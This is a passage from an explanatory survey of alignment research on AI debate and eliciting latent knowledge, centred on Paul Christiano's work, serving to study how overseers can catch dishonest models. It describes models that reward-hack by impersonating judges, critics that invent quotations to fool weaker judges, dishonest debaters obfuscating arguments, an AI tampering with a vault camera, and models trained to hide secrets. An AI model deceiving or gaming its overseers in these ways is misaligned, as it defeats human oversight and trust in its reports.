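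Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could probably explain why one argument is much easier to check than the other. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a convincing version for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible subclaims, each about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, until enough of them are false to support that answer. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks a hundred at random will miss it nine times out of ten, and a judge who could check nearly all of them wouldn't need a debate.

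The 2018 theorem avoided this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can trust only conclusions that the honest side has the resources to verify. They thought many important decisions fell outside that limit, partly because experts know things from experience that they can't explain to a layperson. Amplification has the same limit, as one would expect from Christiano's view of the two methods.

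Later protocols recover part of the guarantee. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) show that if a task takes *T* steps to solve, an honest debater can win in on the order of *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater sets out its reasoning step by step, the other can stop it at a step it disputes, and the judge rules on that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is. With a long legal contract, for example, a person might need to read only a few sentences. But the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that careful people could have checked, so the method doesn't cover an expert's unexplained intuition. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), also a theoretical result, shows that a judge needs to inspect very little of a transcript.

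Brown-Cohen and others addressed obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and no longer has to identify the false one. Suppose there are ten parts, one is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can rate each at 90%, and the prover can't exploit the errors because it doesn't know where they are. If the parts are independent, those ratings give the whole claim only a 35% chance of being true. The protocol's guarantee requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities, so an honest debater with a long, fragile proof of a true claim may still lose.

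### Experiments with weaker judges

Sandwiching is one way to imitate the oversight of a more capable system. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalized it in 2022. Non-experts use a model that is better than they are at some task and try to match the performance of experts, who can check the result. Many debate experiments put a weaker model in the non-expert's place.

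The early results depended on what the judge could see. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a study in which members of New York University's debating team argued about long stories the judges hadn't read. Judges reached about 84% accuracy, roughly ten points better than with consultancy, but after months of practice they still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models also helped when the judge couldn't see the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind got weaker, mixed results when nothing was hidden from the judge. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages.

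In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of games. In debates over TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, allowing for a chain of overseers in which each supervises a somewhat stronger model. Debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for three other oversight games. Debate's result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

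Debate can also supply the right-or-wrong labels for a model's answers during training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a problem and defend its solution. In debate, but not in consultancy, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then labeled the solution right or wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The table shows the change from consultancy to debate in a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally.

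| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

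Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarizing them. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. Using only one critique requires less computation, but it departs from the 2018 proposal, in which the exchange itself was supposed to expose the lie.

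### Training with debate

Training is a harder test because it can lead to reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and never saw the correct answers. In the baseline, the judge scored each solution alone. In the debate version, the trained model also learned to play a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell.

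The baseline quickly began reward hacking, with its reward rising as its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the opponent. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because on tasks without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

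The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, but they think a model trained by debate will probably learn to exploit its judge unless something restrains it. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and the judge accepted them. Adding a rebuttal helped in that case. In a separate experiment, they trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to tell good solutions from bad ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, which casts some doubt on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

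It is still the best evidence that debate can improve training, though only in mathematics. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 raised accuracy on easier problems, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

### Learning and selective evidence

Most of the theory shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy but doesn't show that a model can learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the models learn the judge's standards only from its verdicts. It constructs cases where opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Judging errors can also multiply, because for any constant *d* there are problems where *k* wrong verdicts lead to at least about *dk* mistakes by the learner. With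 *d* = 10, a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could leave the model wrong in roughly 10%. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close ordinary tasks come to them.

The central claim of debate concerns lies, so it gives no protection against true statements chosen for another purpose. For example, a debater could correctly show that a bridge is safe while choosing only evidence favorable to one supplier. The judge would reach the right verdict but could come away with a biased view of the supplier. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyze this problem in the doubly-efficient protocol, where a debater reports probabilities and can deviate slightly without losing the debate. By shifting its reports, the debater can pass the judge information about an unrelated matter, and the total amount can grow with every round. Holland and colleagues reduce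 the problem by checking for persistent deviations across several rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

### Christiano's part in debate

Christiano clearly influenced debate personally, since he co-wrote the founding paper and the study that found debate's main weakness. Debate is also closely linked to his essays. Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", an idea that began on Christiano's blog. When Filan asked Barnes in 2021 what debate was, she began by relating it to Christiano's amplification. But Irving was the lead author of the founding paper, and its reference list includes the 2018 amplification paper and none of the essays.

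Bowman said that the agenda he pursued with colleagues at Anthropic and New York University had grown "as a fork" of older alignment ideas, especially the debate paper, and that they owed these ideas a big debt. His group changed the original proposal by letting the debaters and judge talk freely and by aiming only at questions whose full argument a person could follow. The original also covered arguments too large for anyone to read.

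Recent papers by Engels and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues also cite the 2018 papers on debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, but no essays from the blog. These researchers may still have read the essays, since people usually cite the formal paper once an idea has one. Some of Christiano's informal writing did enter the technical literature. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit a 2020 forum post by him and Barnes with cross-examination. The clearest use of the essays is in the write-up on obfuscated arguments, where Christiano refers readers to two of his own essays for what it means for a model to know something.

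## Eliciting latent knowledge and the Alignment Research Center

Debate and amplification break a model's work into steps that people can check, but some of what a model learns may not break down that way. A plan can look safe at every point a person can inspect and still be harmful, and the model may have had to work out the harm to predict the plan's results. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

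### The essays before the report

Christiano wrote about an early form of the problem in 2016, calling it "informed oversight". An overseer who rewards an agent for good actions has to understand those actions. A later essay gives the example of an agent defending a computer system from attackers, where the overseer may see everything the agent sees and still miss what the agent has understood. One idea was to have the agent explain each action and to reward informative explanations. Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the reward for explanations conflicts with the reward for actions whenever a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action.

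In 2020 Christiano described the same difficulty as one of "inaccessible information." To predict what Alice will say, a model may form a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but developers can check only its predictions. He expected a lot of important knowledge to be impossible to check in this way. People who could use only the checkable part would be like a company run entirely on tests of easily measured quantities, which would let its code and reputation decay because no test covered them. For this reason he doubted that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own.

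He returned to the problem in several forum posts in 2021. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers training a model on questions that people can answer confidently, in the hope that it will answer other questions honestly too. The model might learn to do that, or it might learn to predict what a person would say. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* puts the second possibility into symbols. Let ω be what a person observes, *s* a possible history of the world, and O(*s*) what the person would observe if *s* were the true history. An idealized person works out how likely each history is and answers question *q* accordingly:

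HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω))

A model that has learned this function gives only answers that a person could infer from ω, even if the model has much better information.

These posts led directly to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), which the Alignment Research Center published that December. Two write-ups by people who worked with Christiano show the steps in between. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* examines problems with one of his proposals, and *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* has a note saying that the ELK report made it obsolete. In the report, Christiano and colleagues cite the essay on informed oversight and other posts at ai-alignment.com, and say that one of their approaches generalizes a method from his 2021 post "Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of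 predicting human answers". They also tell readers to credit researchers at MIRI, who had worked on matching an AI's concepts to human ones long before they did. The center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, claims a modest contribution, which was to present many possible approaches and explain more precisely why the problem seems hard.

When Filan introduced his interview with Christiano that month, he described the center's work as "developing means to align future machine learning systems with human interests". In the report, Christiano and his co-authors set a narrower goal, which was to find a training method that would get honest answers to plain questions about the world, such as whether a diamond is still in a room.

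### The diamond and the camera

In the report's example, an AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. A prediction model uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people, and carries it out. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

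More cameras would help for a while, but people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask the prediction model instead. If the model correctly predicts what a hacked camera will show, it presumably contains the information that someone will hack the camera.

Developers question the prediction model by adding a second output, called the reporter, which uses the model's internal calculations to answer in ordinary language. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure what happened. This training could produce two very different reporters.

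The direct translator converts the prediction model's latent knowledge into human terms. For example, if the model represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and reports whether they are in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

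| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond and the camera still shows it | No | Yes | No |

Developers can't add the third case to the training data, because the people labeling it would get it wrong. The two reporters give the same answers on everything else, so the data doesn't favor the honest one. If people mislabel a few cases, the data favors the simulator, which copies their mistakes.

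### A fix and its counterexample

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. The situation may be unlikely, but it must be coherent, and the reporter's answer in it must be plainly wrong.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

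The breaker replies with a better simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses as an ideally thorough person would. It matches the operator's labels whenever the prediction model has learned how the trick works, so it does as well in training as the translator. But if the AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, the simulator will still report that the diamond is safe.

The builder can then use amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling to teach the human overseers more. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that these methods work perfectly. They still found a counterexample, because training a model to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. A network might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the computation needed by a system that could tell people why. With equal computation, the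 overseers would fall behind the model they were overseeing. This limit is more basic than the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano had found in debate, since it applies even if every debater is honest.

Other proposals leave the data unchanged and penalize some feature of the simulator. One would reward reporters for answering early in the prediction model's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the prediction model has computed that the robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator has to wait for the finished footage. The breaker responds with a robber who hacks the camera first and decides later whether to steal. The hack settles what people will believe before the diamond's fate is decided, so the fastest reporter answers "safe".

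### The contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to play the builder, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method. The center received its first 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. *ELK prize results* reported final totals of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for $274,000 altogether.

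A prize meant that a proposal survived the counterexamples already on the center's list, not that it worked. Sam Marks won one for the idea that a reporter's answers shouldn't jump when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might put a screen showing fake footage in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. At that point the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's answer hardly changes. The center replied that a small change inside the prediction model needn't be a small change in the world. If the model stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would change the model very little but the sentence's meaning a great deal.

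Several ideas were new to the judges, but most submissions explored approaches the judges had already considered. So many people independently thought of the same approaches, which suggests that the center hadn't overlooked an easy solution.

### Is the worst case the right test?

Christiano and colleagues insisted on a method with no known counterexample because they feared that one suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could develop a replacement. They also thought this strict standard sped up research, because a person can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The report gave Christiano's own estimates of perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

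One objection is that ordinary training may generalize well enough. The prediction model already has to understand the situation, so translating that understanding may be the easiest way for a reporter to answer. Christiano and colleagues called this "prima facie plausible". The center also described a common view among machine-learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest requires only small changes. The center replied that a model might develop an entirely new way of predicting the world, in which case an honest reporter would need a whole new translation at once, and imitating people could be simpler.

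In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano had already called for experiments on whether models trained to be honest where people can check would stay honest where they can't. A 2023 OpenAI study of "weak-to-strong generalization", led by Collin Burns, came close to this. The team trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the smaller model, and the best method brought it to roughly the level of GPT-3.5. So a strong model doesn't have to copy all its supervisor's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than the small model's errors were for GPT-4.

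The objection has therefore gained some support since 2021. The counterexamples show that nobody has a reason to expect honesty from an arbitrary model, but they don't estimate how likely dishonesty is. The lack of a reason matters if the model is powerful enough. For an emergency, the report recommended something less strict than its research standard, which was that developers train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

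### Looking for the truth inside models

Other researchers skipped the reporter and searched for knowledge in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The best-known early method came from a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues, "Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision". They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and looked for a pattern in the activations that gave the statements probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋. They chose the pattern that minimized

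(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to one, and the second is small if one of them is close to zero. The method does not use the correct answers, but across six models and ten datasets it was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

But consistency is a weak test of truth, as the ELK report had argued by imagining a dishonest reporter that learns to look consistent. A person's beliefs are also mostly consistent. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind showed that many patterns unrelated to truth satisfy the formula equally well. In their experiments the method often found the most prominent feature, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the text.

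In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the research group EleutherAI credits Christiano and the center with identifying the problem that its project studies. At EleutherAI, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, using prompts without Bob. On prompts with Bob, the classifier recovered 89% of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful performance, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it was trained on. The models evidently still represented the correct answers internally when their outputs were wrong.

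In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked. Several techniques helped an auditor guess the secret. One of the most effective was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

This work has shown that models can contain more accurate information than they output, and that simple tools can often retrieve it. It hasn't solved the diamond problem, because the experimenters always knew the right answer and had usually planted the falsehood themselves. A classifier that works on questions people can check might instead detect the model's prediction of human opinion on questions they can't check.

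### Heuristic arguments

The center pursued a different approach, which Christiano and colleagues had called their most promising in 2021, though they admitted it was vague. A translator's answers are consistent because they reflect the prediction model's knowledge, while a simulator searches for a consistent story that people would accept. If developers could identify why a model's answers were consistent, they could reject the simulator.

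This requires a theory of explanations for neural networks, which are too messy for full mathematical proofs. In "Formalizing the presumption of independence" (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu studied a looser kind of reasoning, in which one assumes two quantities are unrelated until someone shows otherwise. For example, about 7% of numbers near one million are prime. If the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about 0.5% of the time. That estimate should rise once someone points out that *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is. The paper poses the open problem of finding a general rule for revising estimates in this way without accepting misleading arguments. The Alignment Research Center called this problem central to its approach to ELK.

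The intended use was mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would explain why the camera ordinarily shows a diamond, namely that the diamond is there and reflects light into the lens. They would raise an alarm if the camera showed a diamond in a new case and that explanation didn't account for it. They wouldn't need to understand the tampering or translate the model's concepts, so this would avoid much of the original problem. But the method depends on explanations that nobody could yet produce for a large network.

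The center then turned to simpler tests of whether it understood a network. One was to estimate how often a model produces a very rare output, since a failure that occurs once in a billion uses won't show up in ordinary testing. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried this on small language models. Extrapolating from the models' internal activations gave better estimates than random sampling but worse ones than importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output. By late 2025 the center's main goal was to produce "mechanistic" estimates, derived from a network's structure, that are at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a set of test networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Its researchers could explain some of the smallest networks but could not yet explain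 one with a few hundred parameters.

That is far from the models companies sell, which have billions of parameters or more. The center has made its question much more precise and found ways to measure progress on it, but it still has no training method that reliably produces the direct translator. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress, or a clear sense of why the problem is hard, by the end of 2022.

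### Christiano's view in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano, the center's founder, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

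He didn't assess ELK or any particular oversight method, but he warned bluntly about ordinary training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to make agents get "as much reward as they can". He had long thought this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done, and he believed recent incidents showed that the danger was more than theoretical. His worry closely resembles the one about the automated company in "Prosaic AI alignment".

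His concern had become urgent because AI might soon do AI research by itself. He thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of full automation, he wrote, algorithms might improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected this to lead to superintelligence, and people to lose control of it permanently unless alignment became more robust. He said joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".
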